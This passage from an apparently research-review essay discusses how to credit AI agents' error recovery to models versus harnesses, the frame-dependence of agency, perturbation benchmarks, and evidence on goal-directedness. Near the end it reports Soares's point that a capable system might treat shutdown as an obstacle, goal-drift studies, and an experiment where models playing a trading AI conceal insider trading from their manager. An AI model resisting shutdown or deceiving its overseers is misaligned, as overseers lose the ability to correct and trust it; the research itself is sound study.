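6. Use one fixed check to decide whether each run got back on track within k steps, and record separately whether it finished the task.

This extends Xiao and colleagues' paired branches from one model to two. Here are some invented results:

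| Share of runs that recover | Recovery code off | Recovery code on |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 40% |
| Stronger model | 50% | 90% |

Replacing the weaker model with the stronger one adds 30 points with the code off and 50 with it on. Turning on the code adds 20 points with the weaker model and 40 with the stronger one. If the two improvements were additive, making both would raise the 20% starting rate to 20 + 30 + 20 = 70%. The actual rate is 90%, so the interaction is 20 points. It might arise because, after the code restores damaged files, the stronger model tries something new while the weaker one repeats its mistake.

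Together, the two changes raise recovery by 70 points, but the results don't dictate how to divide them. If the model comes first, it gets 30 points and the code gets 40. If the code comes first, it gets 20 and the model gets 50. The Shapley value, which Shah used to divide blame between agents, averages over both orders:

φ_model = ½(30 + 50) = 40 points

φ_code = ½(40 + 20) = 30 points.

The formula credits the model and the harness each with what it adds alone plus half of their interaction. This is a reasonable convention when someone needs a single figure for each part, but the equal split comes from the formula, not the experiment, so a report should also give all four percentages.

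The size of the interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Starace's statistical test uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. On that scale, adding the two effects would give a recovery rate of about 73%, 17 points below the actual 90%.

An interaction takes many runs to measure because it is calculated from four percentages, each with its own sampling error. With 100 independent runs in each cell, the 20-point interaction would have a standard error of 8.6 points and a 95% interval of about 3 to 37 points. Halving that standard error would take 400 runs per cell.

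The 40 points credited to the model also measure only the gain from replacing this weaker model with this stronger one. If the experimenter had started from a model that never recovered, with or without the code, the same stronger model would have been credited with 70 points and the same code with 20.

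## Whether the agent boundary is a fact or an observer's choice

An experiment can measure how much a model and a piece of recovery code each contribute, but it can't settle whether the agent is the model alone or the model together with its harness, because the measurements are the same under both definitions. Turning off the recovery code removes outside help under the first definition and disables part of the agent under the second.

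*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the same problem affects agency in general, and that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first making choices that the system doesn't settle.

### Four conditions and four prior choices

Abel and colleagues start from a definition that they take largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. A system has agency if it meets four conditions:

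- Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
- Source of action: the system produces its own actions.
- Normativity: the system has a goal or norm that regulates what it does.
- Adaptivity: the system adjusts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of the goal.

Each condition requires a prior choice, and Abel and colleagues call the four choices together a reference frame.

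To judge whether something is an individual, an observer has to choose where to draw its boundary. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person uses a stick, and an observer can treat the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.

An observer needs a causal model to identify the source of an action. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall's movement comes from the ball and its operator, whereas a bird's wingbeat comes from the bird. Which parts of a system count as sources depends on which variables the model includes.

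Goals are harder because any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° behaves exactly as if its goal were 20°. Researchers who try to infer a reward function from behaviour face the same problem, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good and so fits all behaviour. They have to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to rule out the useless answers.

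Whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes count. A fixed rule that maps each input to an output is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

The retry rule in event 1 of the coding run resends the request after a timeout and stops after a success. This counts as adapting its output to get the package on the generous standard, but not on the strict one, because the rule itself stays the same.

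This argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. The four choices also differ more than their shared name suggests. Changing the standard for adaptivity can change the verdict on the same retry rule, whereas changing the boundary changes which system is being judged. The model alone keeps nothing between calls, but the model and harness together keep a record of the first patch, and these statements are consistent because they describe different systems. Abel and colleagues accept that individuality may differ from the other conditions in this way, which is why they rest their case on all four. For error recovery, though, the boundary matters most, and people who seem to disagree about what "the agent" did may only mean different things by the phrase.

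### What changes with the boundary

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, states the point mathematically for reinforcement learning, where a program looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward. A program that plays video games often shrinks the screen image before processing it further. This step can count as the first stage of the agent or the last stage of the environment. The program behaves the same way in both cases, but several quantities in the theory change.

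One of them is the value of a situation, the reward that the best policy can expect from there. In Jiang's smallest example, situations A and B are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The program can't tell them apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that hides the difference belongs to the environment, the agent faces a single situation with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is correct. If that step belongs to the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the prediction is off by 0.5 every time.

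The optimal policy can change too. In a simplified version of another of his examples, a player picks one of two coins, which land heads 90% and 60% of the time, and then earns a point for calling the toss correctly. A camera films the coin, but a filter blanks the picture before the player calls.

- If the filter belongs to the environment, the player has no information about the toss. The best policy is to pick the 90% coin and call heads.
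- If the filter belongs to the player, the player's input includes the result. The best policy for that input is to call whatever the camera shows, and either coin will do.

Jiang notes that the expected return of any fixed policy is the same wherever the boundary lies, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. For example, a player who always picks the 90% coin and calls heads earns an average of 0.9 points per toss, regardless of the boundary.

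The context-building procedure C_h in a coding agent resembles the filter. Suppose it cuts the failed first patch from the context to save space, and the model writes the same patch again. The model alone may have made the best choice its context allowed, but the model and harness together repeated a mistake that was still recorded in their stored state. The tests fail again wherever we draw the boundary, so the boundary doesn't affect the pass rate of a fixed configuration, but it does affect whether we judge that "the agent" could have done better.

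*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experimental test for agents. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. In the paper's simplest example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is usually on the right. If the ice changed so that the mouse usually slipped, a mouse that had learned of the change would head left. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe became wider.

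A thermostat on its own fails this test. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained policies the same way, because the training process adapts but a frozen policy doesn't.

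Kenton and colleagues, as quoted by Abel and colleagues, acknowledge that finding an agent is "relative to a frame – a choice of variables that appear in our causal model". In one of their examples, an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic, which predicts the reward that each action will bring. A detailed causal model of this system contains two agents with different objectives, and a coarser one with fewer variables contains a single agent. Kenton and colleagues consider both accurate, so an observer can choose the level of detail. But a third model, which includes only the critic as an agent, wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

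The test separates the retry rule from the model in the coding run. If the package server began to block any client that resent a request, the retry rule would keep resending until a programmer changed it. The model's weights are frozen too, but if its context included a notice about the block, it might fetch the package from somewhere else. Kenton and colleagues readily count people as agents, partly because anyone can tell them in words that the consequences of an action have changed. A language model can also receive this information in words, if the harness passes it on.

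### The coding run under four boundaries

The table applies four boundaries to the coding run, counting the rollback rule as part of the harness.

| Boundary | Event 1: download times out | Event 2: first patch fails | Event 3: reviewer rejects second patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | Help from outside | Shared: the model writes a new patch, but the test result and the new call come from outside | Mostly help: the model writes the third patch, but the rejection, the reason and the rollback come from outside |
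| Model and harness | The agent's own, apart from the installer's success code | Shared: the loop is inside, the test runner outside | Shared: the rollback is inside, the rejection and the reason outside |
| Model, harness and tools | The agent's own | The agent's own, though the tests come from the developer's repository | Shared: only the reviewer's part is outside |
| Whole pipeline | The agent's own | The agent's own | The agent's own |

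Every row describes the same run. Under the narrowest boundary, the agent got past none of the three obstacles without help, and under the widest it got past all of them.

Learning that an agent recovered by itself is less informative as the boundary widens, because once the reviewer is inside, hardly anything that could have helped is left outside. Wider boundaries also change what counts as an obstacle. The developer never received the first two patches, so under the widest boundary events 2 and 3 are corrections to drafts.

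Even "model only" can mean either the author's series of calls, as in the table, or the trained weights. If the reviewer is a second copy of the same network, the same weights produced both the bad patch and its rejection. Event 3 then counts largely as the model's own recovery under the second meaning, although the author's context contained no sign of a fault until the rejection arrived.

### What counts as a perturbation

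People who study persistence often disturb a task to see whether the agent still reaches the outcome. A disturbance has to come from outside the agent, so the boundary also determines what counts as one. Xiao and colleagues, for example, replaced a model's current observation with an old one while leaving the simulated home unchanged. This was an outside disturbance if the agent is the model alone, but if the agent includes the harness, it was an internal fault in how the system passed observations to its model.

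In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) disturbed four sources of information separately. The examples below come from their illustrative coding task.

| Source | Example of a perturbation | For the model alone | For the model and harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Names the wrong branch of the code | Outside disturbance | Outside disturbance |
| Procedures and skill documents | "Merge before test" replaces "test before merge" | Outside disturbance | Internal fault if the harness supplies the document, outside disturbance if the user does |
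| Context carried over from earlier work | An earlier error report is missing | Outside disturbance | Internal fault |
| Tool descriptions | A tool appears under a slightly wrong name | Outside disturbance | Internal fault |

The last two columns apply this section's boundaries and are not part of Xu and colleagues' design. The tools stayed the same, and only their descriptions changed.

Xu and colleagues altered each source in three ways, by removing needed information, adding irrelevant information or substituting false information. This gives 12 kinds of perturbation. They took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (investment banking, consulting and corporate law) and Toolathlon (long tasks across software applications). Ten models attempted every task once without a perturbation and once with each of the 12. All the models ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line harness,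 with the same retry policy.

Every model scored lower with perturbations on both benchmarks. The average fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative loss of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a loss of 26.4%. The size of the drop varied widely between models. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 85.5 to 80.6, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 88.0 to 47.0. Each model's unperturbed score comes from only 25 runs per benchmark, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for single models.

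The most damaging source also depended on the benchmark. Among the five models with complete results, changes to procedures did the most harm on APEX-Agents, while changes to the user's request, especially missing information, did the most harm on Toolathlon.

Because the harness was the same throughout, the experiment suits the narrowest boundary, and the differences between models reflect how each one handled faulty input. Under the wider boundary, the 21.8% average mixes two kinds of test. A misleading request tests how the agent copes with a difficult user, while a damaged context or tool description tests how well it tolerates a fault in one of its own parts. The average therefore does not isolate how a complete product responds to outside disturbances.

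One of the APEX-Agents tasks makes the two readings concrete. It asked how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The calculation needs the buyer's valuation multiple (17.1), the multiple it paid for the target (4.5) and the target's earnings ($466 million):

(17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6.

Xu and colleagues deleted the 17.1 from notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but it still appeared twice in the slides available to the agent. The agent calculated 4.5 × 466 = 2,097, which is only the price of the target. Under the narrow boundary, the model received incomplete notes and didn't check them against the slides. Under the wider one, the agent lost a fact from its own memory and didn't look it up again. The agent would also have received credit for asking the user, which would have been outside help under all four boundaries.

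Xu and colleagues also read the full records of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task that it had completed without the perturbation. In 27 of them, the model's output never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and in none did it raise the possibility that someone had altered the input. The audit covers only failures, so it can't show how often expressions of doubt lead to a recovery.

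A separate analysis of another model, Hunyuan-3-High, fits the earlier finding that agents do worse when no message reports an error. False tool descriptions lowered its success by 21.1 points, compared with about 5 points for removing a tool or advertising one that didn't exist. A tool with a false description still runs, whereas calling a missing tool produces an error. The comparison is only suggestive because each group had only about 20 cases and the groups had different tasks.

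### Arguments for a wider boundary

Abel and colleagues cite the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a mind can include things outside the body. In their main example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, keeps a notebook of what he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while another visitor recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for the other visitor, so it should count as part of his memory. Their conditions are that Otto always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there without checking.

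A harness's stored history meets similar conditions. It is available at every call, and the model usually assumes it is correct. By this reasoning, the history is the agent's memory, and a boundary around the model alone excludes it. But as the acquisition task shows, an agent that relies on its notes without checking them is unlikely to notice that a number has been lost.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, reach a wide boundary from a definition of agency. In their account, three things always influence what an agent does and which goals it forms:

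- its accessible history, meaning what this particular system has learned and done
- its adaptive repertoire, the ways it can act, which can grow with experience
- its external environment.

The agent's actions and goals change all three in turn. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that the language models of the time were not yet agents. They conclude the same about Coscientist, a system in which GPT-4 plans and runs chemistry experiments through four modules, because it couldn't add to its modules and started afresh after each experiment.

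Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil are more positive about the "generative agents" that Park and colleagues built in 2023. These are characters in a simulated town, and a language model runs them. Each character has a growing memory, draws general conclusions from it and makes plans that later events can change. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters may count as agents within the simulation. They suggest that a system with this kind of memory and modules it could extend might count as an agent in the real world.

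Some of the systems described earlier are closer to this definition than Coscientist was, since many harnesses now keep a history across a long task. The coding agent keeps a history during its run, although the rollback in event 3 deletes part of it. Whether the agent meets the definition would depend on what it keeps for the next task and whether it can add to its tools.

The definition gives a reason to look beyond the weights, because the model alone has no accessible history between calls. But it doesn't establish where the agent ends. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil define the environment as everything that isn't part of the agent, so anyone who applies the definition must already have drawn the boundary.

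The main objection to the extended mind applies to any wide boundary. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that Clark and Chalmers are too quick to infer that a thing is part of a mind because it interacts closely with that mind. If every cause of a recovery were part of the agent, the agent would include much of the internet. The coding agent couldn't have finished without the package server, the electricity supply or the developer's request, but none of these is part of the agent.

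The objection defeats one argument for a wide boundary, but it doesn't show that the narrow one is right. The model also depends on the processor that runs it, and nobody concludes from this that the weights alone are too wide a choice. Someone who counts the harness as part of the agent can point to more than its influence on the model. The harness keeps this run's history, returns it at every call and carries out the model's actions, while the package server treats this agent like any other client. Whether that makes the harness part of the agent depends on what calling it a part is supposed to explain.

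### Reasons for preferring one boundary

Even if the boundary is a choice, there may be good reasons for choosing one frame over another. Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the prior choices arbitrary, which may suggest that anyone can credit an agent with whatever they like. But their examples support only the weaker claim that a system's behaviour doesn't determine the choice. They leave open which principles are defensible and mention predictive or explanatory power as a candidate.

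Choosing an agent boundary is like choosing the zero point for a mountain's height. A pilot has good reason to measure from sea level, and a walker from the valley floor. Once they agree on a zero point, a figure for the height is either right or wrong, and the difference in height between two summits is the same whichever zero point they use. Similarly, whether event 1 was the agent's own recovery depends on the boundary, but under every boundary a timer detected the timeout and the model had no part in the retry. It is therefore a mistake to call event 1 the model's own recovery.

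For prediction, the best boundary is the smallest one that contains what the prediction needs. To predict whether a brief network fault will end a run, an engineer needs to know the retry settings and hardly needs to know which model is running. To predict what the second patch will contain, the engineer needs to know the model. How much the harness helps in predicting overall success depends on the conditions. Knowing the harness would have added little to a prediction on Liu and Han's hard tasks, but a good deal in Lewis's tests, where context and time were limited.

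Another approach is to swap parts and see what stays constant. If a recovery still happens with a different model, it doesn't depend on that particular model, and event 1 fits this description. But the part that stays constant may be something nobody would call an agent. In Anthropic's hosted service, for example, the session log outlasts both the harness and the container, even though it can't act.

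Interventions show which components made a difference. Without the reviewer, the second patch would have gone to the developer, so the reviewer mattered to event 3. But switching off the package server would also have changed the outcome, and the server is not part of the agent. Kenton and colleagues' test is more selective because it selects only components that would adapt to new consequences. The reviewer might pass, since it could approve the same patch if its context included a note that the developer wanted a temporary placeholder. But the developer would also pass, and is outside the pipeline. The test can find adaptive systems, but whether two of them form one agent still depends on the level of detail, as it did with the actor and the critic.

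The purpose of the inquiry usually decides where to draw the boundary when these criteria don't. A laboratory choosing between two trained networks can hold the harness fixed and compare the models. A company buying a finished product can't remove its harness, so it has little use for a boundary that leaves the harness out. An engineer who wants to prevent the next bad patch needs to treat the author and the reviewer as separate systems, because they need different repairs.

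The purpose of drawing a boundary also introduces facts, because it determines which components will be present when someone relies on the result. Suppose the company in the example buys the coding agent but turns off the reviewer. The whole pipeline was a reasonable boundary for describing the original run, but the company would be wrong to count event 3 among the recoveries it can expect.

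## What recovery shows about whether models are goal-directed

People also choose a boundary, often without saying so, when they conclude from an agent's recovery that it has a goal. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued that the ability to finish long tasks and the tendency to act as if one wants something are more or less the same property. The argument runs:

1. A long task in the real world involves too many surprises for anyone to plan every step in advance.
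2. A system that finishes such a task must therefore get past obstacles that its plan didn't cover.
3. If each obstacle sent the system off towards a different target, it would rarely reach the one it started with.
4. So a system that reliably finishes long tasks keeps returning to the same target.

Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense". He makes no claim about feelings or inner mechanisms, and he treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree. Nobody thinks an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but people might reasonably start to describe it that way if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

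Soares adds that the target may not be the one the designers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans came to want food, warmth and company, and later invented birth control. A system that is good at getting past obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Critics replied that a language model can do the steering without wanting anything. Suppose a program repeatedly prompts a model with "Given everything that has gone wrong so far, what should I do next to get X?" and carries out each answer. The program and model together get past obstacles and reach X, but the model only answers questions, and it would answer just as readily about Y. The critics accept that Soares can define wanting so that the combined system wants X. They object that arguments about dangerous AI need a want that people can't redirect, and anyone can redirect this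 one by changing the question.

Defenders answered that such a system still wants something, but in a form that people can read and change. They see this as separate from the question of whether the wants of future systems will stay readable, especially after a lot of reinforcement learning.

The defenders are right about the definition, but it applies to whatever system carries out the long task, which here includes the program that keeps prompting the model. Recovery requires an ability to get past obstacles and a target to return to, and these can be in different parts of the system. If the developer in the coding run had asked the same model to delete the failing test, it could have used much the same skills to do so. Getting past many obstacles is therefore good evidence of the ability, but we can learn little from it about where the target comes from.

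The range of obstacles a system can overcome also matters when judging whether it is goal-directed. A chess program steers towards checkmate whatever its opponent plays, but it does nothing if the opponent tips over the board.

Researchers also have to specify the outcome before the test, because any behaviour fits some goal, as with the broken thermostat. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a robot that constantly twitches. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so a theorist can choose one that rewards twitching and model the robot as maximizing it.

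### A random generator and a strong model

Two invented agents show how far apart the ability and the target can be.

The first agent has to fix a program that contains one wrong number. Its generator produces patches at random and takes no input. The harness applies each patch to a fresh copy of the code, runs the tests and throws the patch away if they fail. If each patch has probability p of passing, the chance that at least one of n patches passes is

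1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, the agent succeeds within 500 patches 99.3% of the time. If a harder task lowers p to 0.005, the agent needs 1,000 patches for the same success rate. If someone deletes a patch halfway through, the harness draws another. The agent is robust to both disturbances, but the generator learns nothing from a failure and would produce the same patches if every test passed. The tests and the stopping rule set the target, so with different tests the same generator would appear to pursue a different outcome.

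This works only because the harness checks often. Suppose the program needs ten repairs of this kind. If tests check each repair separately, the agent needs about 10 × 100 = 1,000 patches on average. If a single test checks all ten together, each try succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰, so the agent needs about 10²⁰ tries on average. When outside checks are rare, something in the generator has to steer its proposals toward the outcome. This supports a limited version of Soares's argument, since many real tasks have few reliable checks along the way.

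The other agent is a strong model in a bare loop, with no retry rule, rollback or loop detector. A timeout reaches the model as text, and the model waits and tries again or finds the package somewhere else. With a weak model in the same loop, most of this recovery would disappear. The simple harness mini-SWE-agent, which performed about as well as Claude Code in Liu and Han's study, is fairly close to this design.

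Even a bare loop calls the model again after every step and keeps the developer's request in the context. The model's skill at recovering from errors is in its weights, but it reads the target from the prompt each time it is called.

On an easy enough task, both agents might finish equally often under the same disturbances. We then couldn't tell from their success rates alone which one contained a capable model, let alone a goal-directed one.

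### Four claims that need different evidence

The statement that a model is goal-directed because it recovers from errors can stand for at least four claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This configured system reaches the outcome robustly | Many kinds of disturbance during the run, with the outcome fixed beforehand |
| This model contributes to that robustness | Different models, or different weights, continuing from the same saved errors in the same harness |
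| The model contributes in many harnesses | The same comparison repeated with different tools, prompts and recovery code |
| The model pursues the goal when nothing outside restates it | Runs in which no prompt, test, reviewer or file points to the goal, but the model still steers towards it |

The claim about the configured system is true of the random agent, but the claim about the model's contribution is not. Any other source of random patches with the same pass rate would work equally well.

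There is already evidence that models contribute to error recovery. Li and Cai trained better recovery into a model's weights without changing the harness, and Dokme and colleagues compared models that continued from the same saved mistakes. The evidence across harnesses is more limited, because most studies that crossed models with harnesses measured pass rates rather than recovery.

If a model still pursues a goal after every outside reminder of it has been removed, the goal must come from the weights, because the model keeps no memory between calls.

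Even strong evidence for the other three claims wouldn't establish this one. A model that skilfully served any goal it was given, in any harness, would satisfy all three but might have no goal of its own. Conversely, a model could have a goal in its weights but be too weak to reach it.

### Measuring goal-directedness by prediction

Researchers have tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a score. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, quote a definition from MacDermott and colleagues (2024). A variable D in a causal model, such as an agent's choice of action, is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that the hypothesis "D is optimizing U" predicts D well. For example, a mouse in a maze gets the lowest score for wanting cheese if it moves at random and the highest if it always makes the one best move.

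A simplified calculation shows how this applies to the random agent. Let U be 1 for a patch that passes the tests and 0 for any other. Suppose that 1% of all possible patches pass, and that the patch in question passes with probability q. Compare two predictions of which patch will appear: one treats every patch as equally likely, and the other assumes an imperfect optimizer that finds a passing patch with probability q. The optimizer's average advantage, in bits, is

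q log₂(q/0.01) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/0.99).

- For a single patch from the random generator, q = 0.01 and the advantage is zero.
- For the patch that the harness finally delivers, q is close to 1 and the advantage is about 6.6 bits.
- For the first patch from a model that succeeds half the time, q = 0.5 and the advantage is about 2.3 bits.

The random agent scores zero if D is the generator's output and nearly the maximum if D is the delivered patch. The definition works well in both cases as long as the researcher states which variable they are scoring. The definition doesn't distinguish between a goal in the weights and one in the prompt, because both can make the same behaviour predictable.

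A low score can also come from a lack of ability, and Everitt and colleagues proposed a correction for this in 2025. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe it, the researcher estimates the agent's capabilities in controlled tests, works out the best behaviour possible with those capabilities, and compares this with what the agent does.

In an invented example, two models each repair 40% of the errors they meet. Separate tests show that the weaker model correctly diagnoses 80% of errors and can fix half of those it diagnoses. Its expected rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, so it uses all the ability it has. The stronger model scores 90% on both tests, so its expected rate is 81%. It achieves only about half that rate, so it seems not to use all of its ability.

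This correction matters for experiments on recovery because many of the failures in Dokme and colleagues' scripted tasks, where a repair plan helped so much, probably came from an inability to work out a repair. But the correction depends on the capability tests, and a model that performed below its ability on those tests too would appear fully committed to the goal.

### Looking for the goal inside the model

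Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined tests of behaviour with measurements inside the network. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with about 20 billion parameters, mazes written as text and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The model could see the whole maze, so they could compare its moves with the best moves calculated by an algorithm.

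Arghal and colleagues found that the share of the agent's moves that were optimal fell from 97.3% in 7 × 7 mazes to 78.7% in 15 × 15 mazes. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent's behaviour carries over to equivalent mazes. But the researchers made all these changes before the run. They didn't add walls or move the agent off its path partway through, so the results don't show whether it recovers from disturbances.

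Another test added a key to the maze. When the agent needed the key to open a door, it reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the agent's tendency to go for the key came from the model's weights and not from its instructions, although it could be a habit rather than a goal.

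They then trained probes, small networks that try to read information from the model's internal activations:

1. A probe predicted what was in each square of the maze. It was right for about 70% of squares and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. It did worse on walls.
2. An algorithm calculated the best moves on this decoded map.
3. The researchers compared those moves with the model's actual moves.

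On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. Many errors may have come from the model's imprecise representation of the maze rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. A purely behavioural score can't separate these two causes. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good. Overall, the decoded maps matched the model's moves slightly less well than the real mazes did (82.5% against about 87%).

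Other probes were used to test whether the model's activations encoded a plan. Just before the model answered, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best probe for the next five moves got the whole sequence right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations contain some information about later moves, but not enough to recover a detailed plan.

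A probe can also read information that the model doesn't use. To check this, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, so it's unclear whether the decoded map guides the moves. A model asked only to describe the maze would also need to represent where the goal is. Because the goal square appeared in the prompt, the experiment can't show whether the model would pursue it without a reminder.

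### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behaviour nor internal measurements can give an objective measure of goal-directedness. One of their examples is a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for finding cheese, so an observer can't distinguish a search for it from a random walk. The mouse scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but it would score zero however it moved, so the score doesn't show that it lacks the goal.

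A related problem is how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now or an end to hunger. In the coding run, we would expect the third patch whether the agent's goal was to make the failing test pass, make the program work or satisfy the reviewer.

Agents are also harder to score when they respond to each other. If two mice watch each other while looking for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's strategy. The computation needed to score either mouse grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The author and reviewer in event 3 influence each other in the same way.

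Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system can reveal its goals. Different networks can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier trained to tell from the weights which task a network had learned did no better than chance. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse might look only for something yellow and find cheese because the yellow things in its surroundings are cheese.

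They conclude that a score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system alone. Abel and colleagues similarly claim that agency depends on the frame of reference.

Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a practical reply, that the assumptions behind these measures are useful simplifications and the scores are one tool among several. They are open to this view as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit.

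Experiments on recovery suggest a further reply, that a measure can depend on a framework and still make predictions that turn out to be wrong. A well-chosen disturbance can separate descriptions that predict the same behaviour in an ordinary run. The second patch in event 3 passed the test by returning the expected value. An agent trying only to pass the test would have no reason to change the patch, but one trying to make the program work might replace it after learning of an input that the test doesn't cover, even without a rejection. The agent's response wouldn't identify a unique goal, since someone can always propose a more detailed one, but it could rule out one of the two descriptions.

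The experiment with 1,000 networks is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the classifier read raw weights. Arghal and colleagues' probes instead read activations while the model was working on a task, and they recovered some relevant information. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching how agents behave in realistic simulations under varying constraints, including how persistent they are, which is close to the testing that the claim about a configured system requires.

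### Holding on to a goal given in the prompt

A goal given to an agent at the start of a run may lose influence later. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as reducing the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. News articles and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to switch.

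Let φ_b be the share of the available budget that the agent puts into stocks that serve its goal when there is no pressure, and φ_e the share when there is. The drift score is

GD = max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, for example, the score is 0.2.

The experiment tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Arike and colleagues then added a few sentences telling the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other. Drift fell significantly for every model, with the same weights and tools. How well the agents kept to their goal under pressure therefore depended in large part on the wording of the prompt.

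The results also depended on the model. In a harder version of the task, Arike and colleagues prompted the agents to pursue profit for a while as a means to their real goal, reducing emissions, and then return to that goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always directed its new investments back to the original goal, even after 64 steps (more than 90,000 tokens) of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. The agents were generally worse at selling the stocks they already held than at buying the right new ones.

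Two further tests concerned the cause of the drift. Replacing the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length produced much less drift in most cases, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. Replacing the agent's replies with random text, while keeping the user's messages, produced more drift as the number of replaced replies grew. The models seem to have continued the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

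A model with a high drift score may still have goals. Pressure worked best when the messages appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to show. An agent that abandons the emissions target to help a pension fund may be drifting from its prompt towards something it learned in training.

Arike and colleagues warn against using their tests to compare newer models, because the environment was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models keep to their goal well under direct pressure in a similar stock-trading simulation. But when the context contains the record of a weaker agent that has already drifted, they often continue the drift instead of correcting it. This is a failure to recover from an error already in the record. When agents take over each other's work, the harness determines whether that record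 reaches the next agent, so a model that keeps to its goal in a single-agent test may not do so in such a system.

One agent's persistence can hinder the whole system. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift in which an agent puts its own role ahead of the shared task, as when a verifier keeps rejecting results that are already good enough. If the reviewer in event 3 rejected every sound patch, it would be steadily pursuing its own assignment while keeping the developer from getting a working program.

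All these experiments gave the model its goal in a prompt, so they test how well a model keeps to a stated goal. The results support the claim that models contribute to persistence, but not the claim that a model pursues a goal when nothing outside the model restates it.

### When the prompt supplies the objective

Writing about deception in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that an objective in the prompt can explain a model's goal-directed behaviour even if the model has no objective of its own. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the plan came from whoever wrote the script. Similarly, a model playing a character can work out new ways to serve the character's goal without having that goal itself.

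Shkolnikov, an independent researcher, tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He prompted each model to play Alpha, a trading system that has traded on inside information and must report to its manager, Amy. He measured the probabilities each model assigned to a truthful and a false answer, so that a random choice of words couldn't be mistaken for a preference.

The preference for hiding the inside information was higher when Amy didn't already know it than when she did, by 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The size of the difference depended heavily on the question's wording, but the direction was the same for both models. The models' preference therefore depended partly on whether the answer could mislead Amy. This is evidence of a mechanism sensitive to deception, but the role and the situation still came from the prompt.

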